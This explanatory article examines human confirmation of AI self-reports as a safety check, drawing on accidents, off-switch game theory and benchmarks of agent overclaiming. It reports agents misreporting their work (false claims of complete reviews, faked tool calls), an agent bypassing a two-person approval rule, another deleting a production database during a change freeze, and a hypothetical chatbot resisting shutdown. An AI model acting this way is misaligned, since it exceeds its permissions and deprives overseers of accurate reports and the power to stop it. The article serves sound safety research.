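# Human confirmation of an AI system's reported state as a safety check

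## What the check is and how it has failed before

Human confirmation of a reported state is a safety check in which a machine stops, reports something about its own condition, and waits for its user to decide whether it should continue. The check is older than artificial intelligence, since medical equipment and power plants have long shown operators messages about their own condition. It is now also used in AI agents, which are programs built on language models that carry out tasks for someone by running commands, editing files or spending money. A coding agent may report that all the tests passed and request approval to publish the change. A chatbot may report that its instructions look false and wait for a decision on whether to go on.

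### The steps of the check

A system's actual state is the condition that logs, sensors or an outside check would show. For the coding agent, that means whether the software it has written works. The agent produces a self-report, also called its reported state, and asks the person a question. The person may or may not open the test log before answering. An answer that lets the system continue is a confirmation. The system then acts on the answer or, if no trustworthy answer comes, falls back on a safe default such as halting. A stop signal is a report that should halt the system until someone has settled the matter.

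Any of these steps can fail on its own. Sometimes the question never reaches anyone. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) collects 695 incidents involving deployed agents. In one, Amazon's own agent, Kiro, was working on a bug when it caused an outage of about thirteen hours in one of the company's cloud services in mainland China. Kiro had an engineer's high-level permissions and got around a rule that two people must approve any change to live systems. Looking at the evidence is the easiest step for a person to skip, because the check can be completed without it, and the keystroke that confirms is the same whether the person spent ten minutes reading the log or never opened it.

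Self-reports also differ in what they describe, and so in what a person could hold them against:

- A report of work done, such as a coding agent's message that the tests passed. A log can usually settle it.
- A report on equipment or mode, such as a printer's message that it has run out of paper. Someone can open the tray.
- A report of confidence, such as a delivery robot's message that it will probably reach the door. One trip proves little either way; it takes a record of many.
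- A report of internal condition, such as a chatbot's message that something in its instructions may be distorting its answers. The person at the keyboard normally has nothing to compare this with.

Even a truthful report can come too late to be useful. In another incident in the same collection, Replit's coding agent correctly reported that it had deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes, but by then no one could refuse the deletion.

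A person who confirms a system's reported state may be endorsing an all-clear or overriding a warning, and the two can look much alike on a screen. In an endorsed all-clear, the system reports that it is fine and the person agrees. If the report is false, only someone who looks will catch the fault, so agreeing without looking is roughly equivalent to having no check. In an overridden warning, the system reports that something may be wrong and the person tells it to carry on. Overriding the warning without thinking can itself cause harm, because the warning may have been right.

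Three quantities describe how good a warning is. The hit rate is the share of real faults that the check flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of fault-free cases that it flags. The base rate is the share of all cases in which the system is at fault. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent goes wrong in 20 runs out of 1,000, and that its self-report flags 16 of those 20 but also 98 of the 980 sound runs. The base rate is 2 per cent, the hit rate 80 per cent and the false-alarm rate 10 per cent. Although these rates seem respectable, about six in every seven of the 114 warnings the person sees are false. After a week of this, most people will have reasonably learned that the warnings mean little.

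### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), treated tumours with electrons or X-rays. It relied on software for safety functions that its predecessor had left to independent hardware. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) used lawsuits and regulators' files to reconstruct six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

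The Therac-25 could stop itself in two ways. A "treatment suspend" required a complete reset. A "treatment pause", for faults classed as less serious, let the operator resume by pressing the P key, up to five times before the machine suspended treatment. *The Operator Interface*, a sidebar to the article, describes the accompanying messages as cryptic. Some consisted of the word "malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator involved in an overdose testified that she had become insensitive to the messages, and that her training had led her to believe it was virtually impossible to overdose a patient.

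In Hamilton, Ontario, on 26 July 1985, a Therac-25 radiation therapy machine shut down five seconds into a treatment. The console displayed "H-tilt", "no dose" and "treatment pause". The operator pressed P to proceed, expecting the machine to deliver the dose this time, but the same thing happened. After four retries the machine suspended treatment, and a hospital technician checked it and found nothing wrong. An AECL technician later estimated that the patient had received between 13,000 and 17,000 rads, compared with around 200 for a typical single therapeutic dose.

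Eight months later, in Tyler, Texas, an operator typed "x" for X-ray, noticed the mistake, changed it to "e" for electron and started the beam. Her quick editing had triggered a software fault that left the machine's settings inconsistent. The console displayed "Malfunction 54", a pause, and a dose reading of 6 units out of the 202 she had requested. She pressed P to proceed. The patient had felt something like an electric shock the first time, and was getting up to fetch help when the second one hit him. The video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken, so the operator could not see or hear him. She learned that something was wrong when he pounded on the door, and he died five months later.

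The pause was correct as a stop signal on both occasions, but the rest of the self-report was misleading. A display of "no dose", or of 6 units out of 202, suggests that the patient has received too little, so pressing P was the sensible response as well as the easy one. A stricter stop could only have limited the harm. Later simulations of the Tyler accident put the overdose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads in less than a second, so the first dose had been delivered before any message appeared.

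Three weeks after that accident, the same operator got Malfunction 54 again with another patient. This time the intercom worked, and she heard him moaning, rushed into the room and then went for the hospital physicist. The patient still died, but the physicist took the machine out of service at once, and Leveson and Turner describe how he and the operator worked out which keystrokes set off the fault. The working intercom may explain part of the change in her response, but her memory of the March accident must have contributed too.

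After the Hamilton accident, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL to make dose-rate malfunctions end in a full suspend, which would have removed the option of pressing the P key. AECL instead reduced the number of permitted retries from five to three.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a misleading control-room lamp led operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania to believe that an open valve had closed. The relief valve, in the reactor's cooling system, had opened as it should when the pressure rose, but then failed to close, so coolant escaped. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the lamp showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators did not heed other indications, and the leak went on for over two hours. Worried that the system was filling up with water, they also cut the emergency injection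 from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage if they had not done this, even with the valve stuck open.

The lamp was added as a safety improvement after the same kind of valve stuck open at the plant a year before the accident, according to the President's Commission. Checking the lamp against other indicators was hard because more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, with no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and some of the key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) afterwards called on all plants to show the position of relief and safety valves in the control room, as set out in its *Task II.D Reactor Coolant System Relief and Safety Valves Testing Requirements*.

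Nobody at Three Mile Island had to press a key to confirm what the lamp indicated, so the case is relevant to the self-report and the person's look, but hardly to the question or the answer. The same gap between a command and its result exists in software. An agent may report that it has sent an email because it issued the send command or because it checked that the email had gone out, and the wording can be identical in both cases.

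### The pause in today's agents

Runtime approval is the current equivalent of the Therac-25's P key. It interrupts an agent mid-task so that a person can make a decision. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined public documentation for 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found runtime approval in 15. Their survey also covers research prototypes and describes runtime approval along six dimensions.

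| Design choice | Forms in products and prototypes |
|---|---|
| What the person approves | One command or call; a batch of operations; a plan; a set of file changes; a wider permission |
| How finely | Per command, per tool call, per plan or per session; or adjusted to the estimated risk |
| What triggers the question | Every action; an action that would leave the sandbox (a sealed-off workspace); high estimated risk; a match with a dangerous pattern; a rule that the user wrote; low confidence on the agent's part |
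| Which answers the person can give | Allow or deny; "always allow"; edit before approving; approve with comments; graded permissions |
| What the prompt shows | A bare request; the raw command; the command with an explanation of the risk; a comparison of old and new text; a plan; a summary with detail on demand |
| How it limits fatigue | "Always allow"; automatic approval inside the sandbox; screening by risk; one decision per plan or session; no questions at all |

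Most products ask users to approve single commands, and these prompts tend to give the least information, often just the command on one line. Rarer kinds of approval show more, such as a plan or a comparison of old and new text. "Always allow" is the most common way to reduce prompts, but each click permanently widens what the agent may do without asking, and users seldom revoke these permissions. A sandbox avoids this if someone has configured it correctly. The survey cites a figure from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, that automatic approval inside a sandbox reduced that agent's prompts by 84 per cent. In one research prototype, screening by risk blocked every targeted attack in the tests and reduced usefulness by 2 per cent, but none of the 21 products had adopted it.

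The row on triggers matters most for the check on reported states. Only one trigger, escalation when the agent's confidence falls below a threshold, depends on the agent's own state. Microsoft's Agent Framework supports it. The other triggers depend on the action, such as whether it would cross the sandbox boundary or match a forbidden pattern. Evidence from permission prompts therefore applies well to the human side of the check, where users who face a stream of requests become what Wang, Li and Tian call "OK-button machines", but it reveals very little about whether the self-report should be believed.

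Their argument for human approval does not carry over so easily to reported states either. They argue that only the user knows what the user wants, so no model can replace the user in judging whether an action fits. That seems right for actions, but a user has no comparable authority on whether the tests passed or whether something has corrupted the agent's instructions, and may well know less about either than the system's logs record. A person who confirms a reported state without consulting any evidence is guessing about a fact.

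### Direct tests of the whole arrangement

No published experiment appears to have had a language-model agent stop, report its own state, and proceed or halt depending on a person's answer, while the experimenters knew the actual state. One may well exist, though, because the relevant work is scattered across robotics, security and human-computer interaction. Wang, Zhu and colleagues give a reason to expect few such experiments, which is that safety benchmarks for agents fix the user's role in advance and measure whether the model behaved safely. These benchmarks leave out what the user learned and when the user could have stepped in. Incident records can lack this information too, because they capture the exchange between person and agent unevenly.

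The closest example comes from robotics. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes an experiment in which 255 online participants supervised a simulated doughnut delivery. They looked at a map and decided whether to authorise or cancel the trip, and all but a control group also saw the robot's report of its own confidence. This decision is close to a confirmation, but it comes before the task starts rather than during it.

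Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot across a grid with hidden craters. They could let it drive itself, take over the controls or abort. In some rounds, a sentence above the map gave the robot's confidence of reaching the goal, on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". The robot calculated this by simulating the course 100 times and weighing the good outcomes against the bad. Other participants got labels chosen at random, as if from a robot that couldn't assess itself, and everyone also played rounds with no report. Participants had a small stake in the result, losing five bonus points for hitting a crater, three for aborting and a tenth of a point for each manual move.

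Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none, a moderate effect, and people also aborted more often when they had a report. Their stated trust in the robot barely changed. So people can use a self-report, at least when it comes from a simulation of the course ahead. A language model has a weaker basis for reporting on its own reasoning. The test of failure rates left out the random reports, so it cannot separate the benefit of an accurate report from the benefit of any message that makes a person more careful. The robot also never stopped midway to report a problem, so nobody had the chance to tell it to carry on anyway.

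## When a person's answer makes the check better or worse

A person can make the check safer by stopping a faulty system that reports it is working properly, or less safe by letting a faulty system continue after it reports a problem. Whether adding a person makes the check safer overall depends on which happens more often.

### The chance that an unfit system continues

Call a system unfit if its actual state means that it ought to halt. Three quantities then matter:

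- h, the hit rate of its self-report
- c, the chance that the person stops an unfit system that reports that it is fine
- r, the chance that the person waves on an unfit system that reports trouble

An unfit system gives a false all-clear with chance 1 − h, and the person then fails to stop it with chance 1 − c. It reports trouble with chance h, and the person then lets it continue with chance r. Together these give:

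chance that an unfit system continues = (1 − h)(1 − c) + h·r

Now take the person away and let the system halt whenever it reports trouble. It continues only when the self-report misses the fault, which has chance 1 − h. The person therefore adds safety only if:

(1 − h)·c > h·r

A person's answer improves the check only if the person catches more faults after false all-clears than they let through after true warnings.

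Suppose, for illustration, that h is 0.5, c is 0.136 and r is 0.30. The value of c comes from a test that Anthropic published and Willison describes on his weblog, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts. The values of h and r are assumptions. An unfit system then continues 58.2 per cent of the time, with 43.2 percentage points from false all-clears that the person accepts and 15 from warnings that the person overrides. If the system halted at every warning without asking anyone, it would continue 50 per cent of the time.

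The table repeats the calculation for a weaker and a stronger self-report, keeping c at 0.136. The break-even r is the share of true warnings that the person can override before the check becomes less safe than automatic halting.

| Hit rate h | Unfit system continues, halting at every warning | Unfit system continues, with a person and r = 0.30 | Break-even r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 75.1% | 0.54 |
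| 0.5 | 50% | 58.2% | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 41.3% | 0.03 |

The higher the self-report's hit rate, the fewer true warnings the person can override before the check does worse than automatic halting. At a hit rate of 0.2, the person can override half of the true warnings and still do some good, because the report misses so many unfit systems that even an inattentive person catches some of them. At 0.8, overriding one true warning in twenty is already too many. Improving the self-report still makes the whole arrangement safer, since the share of unfit systems that continue drops from 58.2 to 41.3 per cent as the hit rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8. But 41.3 per cent is about twice the 20 per cent that would continue under automatic halting.

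The formula treats c and r as fixed, but they probably aren't. Someone who sees mostly false warnings may override more of them, and someone who comes to rely on the warnings may look less closely at the all-clears. A change to the self-report could therefore also change the person's behaviour, which the table would not capture.

### The price of halting

The calculation so far counts only unfit systems, but sound systems also raise warnings, and somebody has to release those systems. For unfit systems alone, the best arrangement would let the person stop the system but never release it, which would lower the 58.2 per cent to 43.2.

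If 1 per cent of runs are faulty, a hit rate of 50 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent (again illustrative numbers) produce 50 true warnings and 495 false ones in 10,000 runs. Only about 9 per cent of the warnings are real, so a system that halts at every warning stops about ten sound runs for each faulty one.

Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on the stakes. If letting a faulty run continue does less than about ten times as much harm as a needless halt, a person who knows only these rates does better on average by letting the run continue after every warning. That might be a sensible policy for an agent that tidies up a draft, but it would be a terrible one for an agent with access to a customer's production database.

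A person improves the check by releasing false alarms more readily than true ones. Suppose someone opens the logs and as a result releases 90 per cent of the false alarms but only 10 per cent of the true ones. Of the 545 halted runs, about 95 stay halted, and 45 of those are faulty. Someone who releases 30 per cent of warnings without looking also prevents some needless halts, but the runs that stay halted are no more likely to be faulty than before. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (2013) makes the same point about decision aids in general: a person and an aid together outperform either alone only if the person is discriminating about when to accept the advice. In its analysis, the benefit of even a moderate ability to tell good advice from bad outweighed the effort of evaluating the advice.

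### A person who weighs the report

A careful person would treat the system's report as one piece of evidence and combine it with whatever else they can see. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated how much this can achieve. They used signal detection theory, which measures how well a detector separates faulty cases from sound ones. The measure, called sensitivity, is the number of standard deviations between the detector's average readings for the two kinds of case. A detector that is right 69 per cent of the time on both kinds has a sensitivity of about 1.

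The gains are small. If the person and the alert both have a sensitivity of 1, the best possible combination reaches about 1.3. If the alert's sensitivity is 2 and the person's is 1, the combination reaches about 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing. The self-report in the example above, with a hit rate of 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, has a sensitivity of about 1.64. A person with a sensitivity of 1 could raise that to about 1.8 at most, by Meyer and Kuchar's approximation.

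These are upper limits for someone who gives the alert the weight it deserves. Someone who trusts a good alert too little can do worse than the alert would alone, and someone who trusts a poor alert too much can do worse than an unaided person. The margin for error is smallest when the person and the alert differ a lot in ability. Meyer and Kuchar also review experiments in which people adjusted too little to an alert. In one, participants listened for a sound with a visual cue to help, and mostly gave the cue too little weight. When the cue was highly valid, they gave it too much weight and seemed to pay less attention to the sound, even though the sound alone was easier to detect than the cue.

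The calculation assumes that, for any actual state, errors in the person's information are unrelated to errors in the alert. That is reasonable for an operator who can see the patient through a window. It fails for a user who judges an agent's work by reading the agent's summary, because whatever misled the agent will also have affected the summary. In that case, the calculation overstates even the modest gains above.

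### The off-switch game

Other work considers when a machine should ask at all. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it is uncertain how much a particular action would be worth to them, whereas switching the robot off is worth zero. The robot moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or press the off switch.

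Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The expected value of acting at once is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. A human who knows the true value and always answers correctly allows the good action and blocks the bad one, so the expected value of asking first is 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human gives the wrong answer with probability e, that value falls to 6 − 10e, so asking is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4.

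The limit of 0.4 is the robot's chance of being wrong if it acts. If the robot were 90 per cent sure that the action was good, acting would be worth 8 and asking would be worth 9 − 10e, where e is the human's error rate. The human could then err at most one time in ten before asking became worse than acting. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, asking is better than acting only if the human errs less often than the robot's best guess would. Similarly, in the break-even condition for reassurance, a better self-report leaves less room for a careless answer.

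Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general version. With a perfectly rational human, asking is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that the action could turn out either good or bad. With a less than rational human, the result depends on how uncertain the robot is. If its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking over the next best option is:

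σ² × (how steeply the human's chance of allowing the action rises with its value) − |μ| × (the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess)

If a person approves everything, their answer doesn't depend on the action's value, so the first part of the formula is zero. When the robot's best guess is to act, as after an all-clear, the person never overrules it, and asking has the same value as not asking. When its best guess is to switch itself off, as after a warning, the person always overrules it, and asking is worse than switching off by |μ|.

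Their example of an unfit judge is a toddler riding alone to preschool in an autonomous car. The car should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler could hardly understand a fault, let alone respond to it.

Applying the game to reported states needs care because, as with runtime approval, the human is the authority on what they want but not on the system's condition. In the game, asking also has no downside, and the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. An agent that could get more information by rerunning its tests might do better to do that before interrupting anyone.

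Later papers changed the game's assumptions about the human. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the game beyond a model of human error in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human as boundedly rational and warns that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain of what the human wants and regards the human as irrational.

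### Obeying an imperfect person

If people make mistakes, perhaps the system should sometimes disregard their answer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that takes a series of orders from a human who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot tries to infer the human's preferences from the orders so far. They prove that blind obedience is the best policy only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, a robot with a correct model of the human does better by occasionally disobeying. The more error-prone the human, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also learns more slowly because the orders are noisier.

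The proof depends on the robot having the right model. In simulations, Milli and colleagues gave the robot a model of the human's preferences that left out some things the human cared about. The robot then disobeyed more than it should have, and could do worse than by simply following orders. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model did much less harm and made the robot more obedient. They also tried a safeguard in which the robot obeys the first ten orders regardless and compares them with what its model would have recommended. If the two disagree too often, the model is probably missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience in the meantime.

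That conclusion seems right for orders but is less clear for reassurance. An agent that disobeys "carry on" and stays halted usually causes only a delay, whereas one that disobeys "stop" can do almost anything. Milli and colleagues measure obedience as the chance of following whatever order comes, so their results do not separate these cases. The reasoning is also circular, because a system that may be unfit would be using its possibly faulty model of the person to decide whether the person's answer deserves any weight.

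### When only one side knows

The off-switch game assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a user wants to delete some files, and only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant has a piece of code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code is worth:

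| User's system | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair does better, at 1.75, if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code does little harm at worst, so asking about it would only waste the cases in which it works. And because the assistant asks only about the newer code, the user knows which code is waiting when the assistant asks.

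Their general result is that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can decide alone. The result assumes that the AI system reasons correctly from what it observes and shares the user's goals exactly. If both assumptions held, the result would justify a system that never asks about its own condition, since the user usually has nothing to add. But an unfit system may meet neither assumption, which is why the check is needed.

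Giving the user more information can make the assistant ask less. In a variant with three versions, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the assistant always asks if the user can see only the first digit. If the user can see the whole number, the best policy is to ask about one kind of code and run the other without asking, which raises the average value from 1 to about 1.33. Letting the assistant send more messages can also make it ask less. Garber and colleagues prove that more information or communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, so the assistant can ask less without the outcome being worse. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well the arrangement works.

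The guarantee about payoffs no longer holds if the user judges the action without considering what the assistant's decision to ask reveals. Giving such a user better information about everything else can make the outcome worse. Garber and colleagues regard this user as the more realistic model of human reasoning. They study one-round games in which asking for feedback carries no penalty and the human is otherwise rational, and they leave open whether situations like their examples are common in practice.

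Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) analyses this kind of user in more detail. It builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI system either acts or asks and the human either trusts or oversees it. The original off-switch game is the special case in which the human always oversees. In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is about to give way, but the floor operator cannot see this. The retrieval is worth +430 to her if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and before hearing from the robot she puts the chance of a hazard at 30 per cent.

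If the operator treats the robot's request for oversight as routine, she calculates an expected payoff of 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49 and lets the retrieval go ahead. She would overrule the robot only if she put the chance of a hazard above about 34 per cent. Asking also reduces the payoff by 100 in the example, so a robot that predicts she will approve the retrieval does not ask, and the stack falls into the aisle. If both work on the shared understanding that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the request alone is enough for her to halt the retrieval. This requires a change in how she interprets the request, but no change in her competence or the robot's sensors.

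The operator can learn this over repeated rounds by seeing stacks fall. The robot can also keep asking, even though it expects her to tell it to proceed, so that she takes its requests more seriously from the next round on. Tong shows that this can be better overall than never asking, but leaves open how it compares with letting her learn from accidents.

Tong's solution assumes a robot that knows for certain when there is a hazard and asks only then. Real self-reports are less reliable. With the base rate, hit rate and false-alarm rate used earlier, a warning raises the chance of a hazard from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent, far below the 34 per cent needed to justify a halt under Tong's payoffs. An operator who weighed the warning perfectly would still let the robot continue, and on average she would be right to. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to just under 1 per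 cent before the same warning justified a halt. Persuading people to take warnings seriously is therefore not enough if most of the warnings are wrong.

### Vigilance as a condition of control

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what has to be true for a person to be in control of a system that they can shut down. Their running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. It might talk a user out of ending the conversation, or open a new window after the user has closed the old one. They set out three conditions:

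- Obedience: the system is certain to shut down when the person requests it.
- Vigilance: the person requests a shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, letting the system continue is worse on average than stopping it.
- Caution: shutting the system down does no harm on average, so it cannot make itself indispensable.

If all three hold, the person is guaranteed to do at least as well on average as some neutral baseline. Carey and Everitt also prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a form of control in which the system would still not obstruct the person if their wishes changed, as long as the change did not make them less vigilant. The guarantee no longer holds if the person stops being vigilant, however obedient the system is. An agent that asks for confirmation and follows the person's answer exactly is obedient, but this offers little protection if the person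 answers without thinking.

Vigilance in this sense is weaker than it sounds because it depends on what the person can observe. Someone who lets a faulty system continue after a convincing all-clear may still count as vigilant, as may the warehouse operator who waves on a warning that is usually false. The guarantee is also only about averages, so it does not rule out an individual disaster. But vigilance is demanding in that the person must meet the standard every time. Someone who always requests a shutdown meets it trivially but never gets any work done.

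Carey and Everitt compare this with a system that shuts itself down whenever it should, without waiting for instructions. If such a system is also cautious, it gives the same guarantee about average outcomes without needing constant supervision, which they concede may be impractical. But it does not ensure control. In the chatbot example, a system could manipulate the user and ignore their request while still working out correctly when they would be better off without it. This is a reason to keep a person in the check even where the formula favours automatic halting, although it supports the person's power to stop the system much more than their power to override its warnings.

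Carey and Everitt themselves raise a practical objection. Vigilance and caution both depend on what is really good for the person, and a designer who could specify that exactly could build a system to pursue it, with much less need for instructions. They reply that designers may be able to approximate these conditions without fully knowing the person's values, for example by training a system to spell out the consequences of its plans. But their guarantee requires the system to ensure vigilance with probability one, so they expect some existing methods to fall short.

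## How truthfully AI agents report their own work

Whether a person's confirmation makes a system safer depends heavily on h, the hit rate of the system's self-report. When an agent reports on its own work, researchers can measure something close to h because the software that runs the agent usually records every command it issues, every file it opens and every result it gets back.

### Scoring a report against the record

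*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in a final response, an action or level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. In one run, an agent reported that it had read the full source code of a billing service, about 100 files, but the transcript contained text from only 41 of them.

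A reviewer can score this claim by comparing the report with the transcript, without assuming anything about what the agent believed or wanted. The agent may have lost track of its progress, or it may have repeated a phrase that usually appears in such reports. The person reading the report gets the same false assurance either way.

The score also does not depend on the quality of the work. An agent that opens 41 of 100 files and reports 41 has described an incomplete job accurately, which is what a stop signal requires. An agent that opens all 100 but misses a serious flaw has done poor work without overclaiming.

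A person who checks an agent's report against a log needs a log that the agent could not alter. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, into a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and the agents had expected a scorer to inspect those transcripts.

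### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues built a benchmark, OverclaimBench, from five file-review tasks. The agents audited the security of a billing service, reviewed a cloud infrastructure, decided whether a payments service was ready for release, vetted a collection of mathematical proofs, and turned a software team's backlog into a work plan. Each task involved between 100 and 519 files, which all fit within the context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) of all eight proprietary models, so lack of room cannot explain why those models skipped files. In the prompts, the researchers put no pressure on the agents to cheat and asked them to report how they had scoped the review.

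Twelve models attempted each task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models in Claude Code. A file counted as opened if at least one line unique to it reached the agent or one of its subagents (helper agents that take on part of the job).

Even by this generous standard, the agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 per cent of runs. They gave a misleading report in 80.4 per cent of these incomplete runs, falsely claiming a complete review in 52.8 per cent and not disclosing the gap in 27.5 per cent.

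| Model | Runs with a file unopened | Of those: false claim of a full review | Gap not disclosed | Gap admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
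| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

The share of misleading reports ranged from 59 per cent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 per cent for GPT-5.6-luna. Claude Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 both misled in about three-quarters of their incomplete runs, but Fable 5 nearly always did so by making a false claim, and Grok-4.6 mostly by not mentioning what was incomplete.

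In one of the more extreme false claims, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proof files in full after opening only one. The omissions could be harder to spot because each statement might be true. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of the payments service but did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them. Claude Opus 5 gave a useful warning when it reported reading 74 of the 240 proofs line by line and described a group of 113 unread proofs as the main gap in its account.

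To find out whether the gaps mattered, Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each task, such as full payment-card numbers that the billing service stored and returned. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2 per cent of the defects, about 1.8 times the 32.4 per cent that agents missed when they had opened every file. The tasks differed in difficulty, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of skipping files. But agents reported a defect 83.2 per cent of the time when they had read all the relevant lines, and only 1.8 per cent of the time when they had not. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, 76.8 per cent, so a person who approved the work despite such an admission would be overriding a well-founded warning. Their miss rate was high partly because many of them were working on the proofs, where the defects were hardest to find.

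If an unfit system is one that has left files unopened, these reports have a hit rate of 19.6 per cent, the share of incomplete runs in which the agent admitted leaving files unopened. That is close to 0.2, the hit rate of the weakest self-report in the earlier table on the effect of confirmation. OverclaimBench provides no false-alarm rate, because the researchers did not examine whether agents that had opened every file sometimes reported gaps that did not exist.

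In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or prohibited the use of subagents. Requiring them reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600 runs, but the share of incomplete reviews that were reported misleadingly rose from 80.7 to 93.8 per cent. Misleading reports still fell from about 46 to 30 per cent of all runs because there were fewer incomplete reviews to misreport. Tracking only the share of incomplete reviews that were misreported would therefore have given the impression that delegation made things worse.

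These rates come from demanding conditions. Smyth and colleagues used large collections and scattered the evidence for defects across files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker.

The transcripts were enough to establish which files an agent had opened, but another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether the report from each incomplete run contained a false claim, an omission or an admission. It judged each of the 774 incomplete runs eight times, and its verdicts were unanimous for 91.1 per cent of the runs. Most of the disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or left the gap out. This shows that the judge was consistent, but not that it was right. The judge also has the same maker as three of the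 tested models, including the one with the lowest misleading rate.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful without checking the work behind them, but they did not test this. OpenAI had tried training models to admit failure on impossible tasks before it released the three GPT-5.6 models, yet those three gave misleading reports in 93.6 per cent of their incomplete runs.

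### What agents leave out until someone asks

A report can leave a person badly informed even if it contains no false statements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, measured the extent of this problem with a method called CTXGAP. They followed an agent through 37 software repairs and stopped at four points in each: after it had investigated the problem, written a fix, run the tests and assessed the remaining risk. At each point they extracted facts from the full record, such as a failed attempt or an unresolved risk, and turned them into questions. This produced 4,799 questions in total.

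The same model then answered the questions from different material, and a separate judging step gave full, partial or no credit:

| What the reader had | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports and the user's instructions so far | 52.0% |
| Everything that had appeared in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

Xu and colleagues also put the questions to the agent itself, in an isolated copy of the session, and it scored 93.6 per cent. So, when asked, the agent could supply most of what its reports had left out.

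In one repair to Django, a framework for building websites, the agent noticed that its fix might cause a server error for users with certain custom accounts who changed their password and then used another device. The site should have logged them out instead. A reader of the full record could describe what would trigger the error, but a reader of the reports could not. Even after the final step of the 30 repairs that passed hidden tests, readers of the reports scored 34.8 percentage points lower than readers of the full record.

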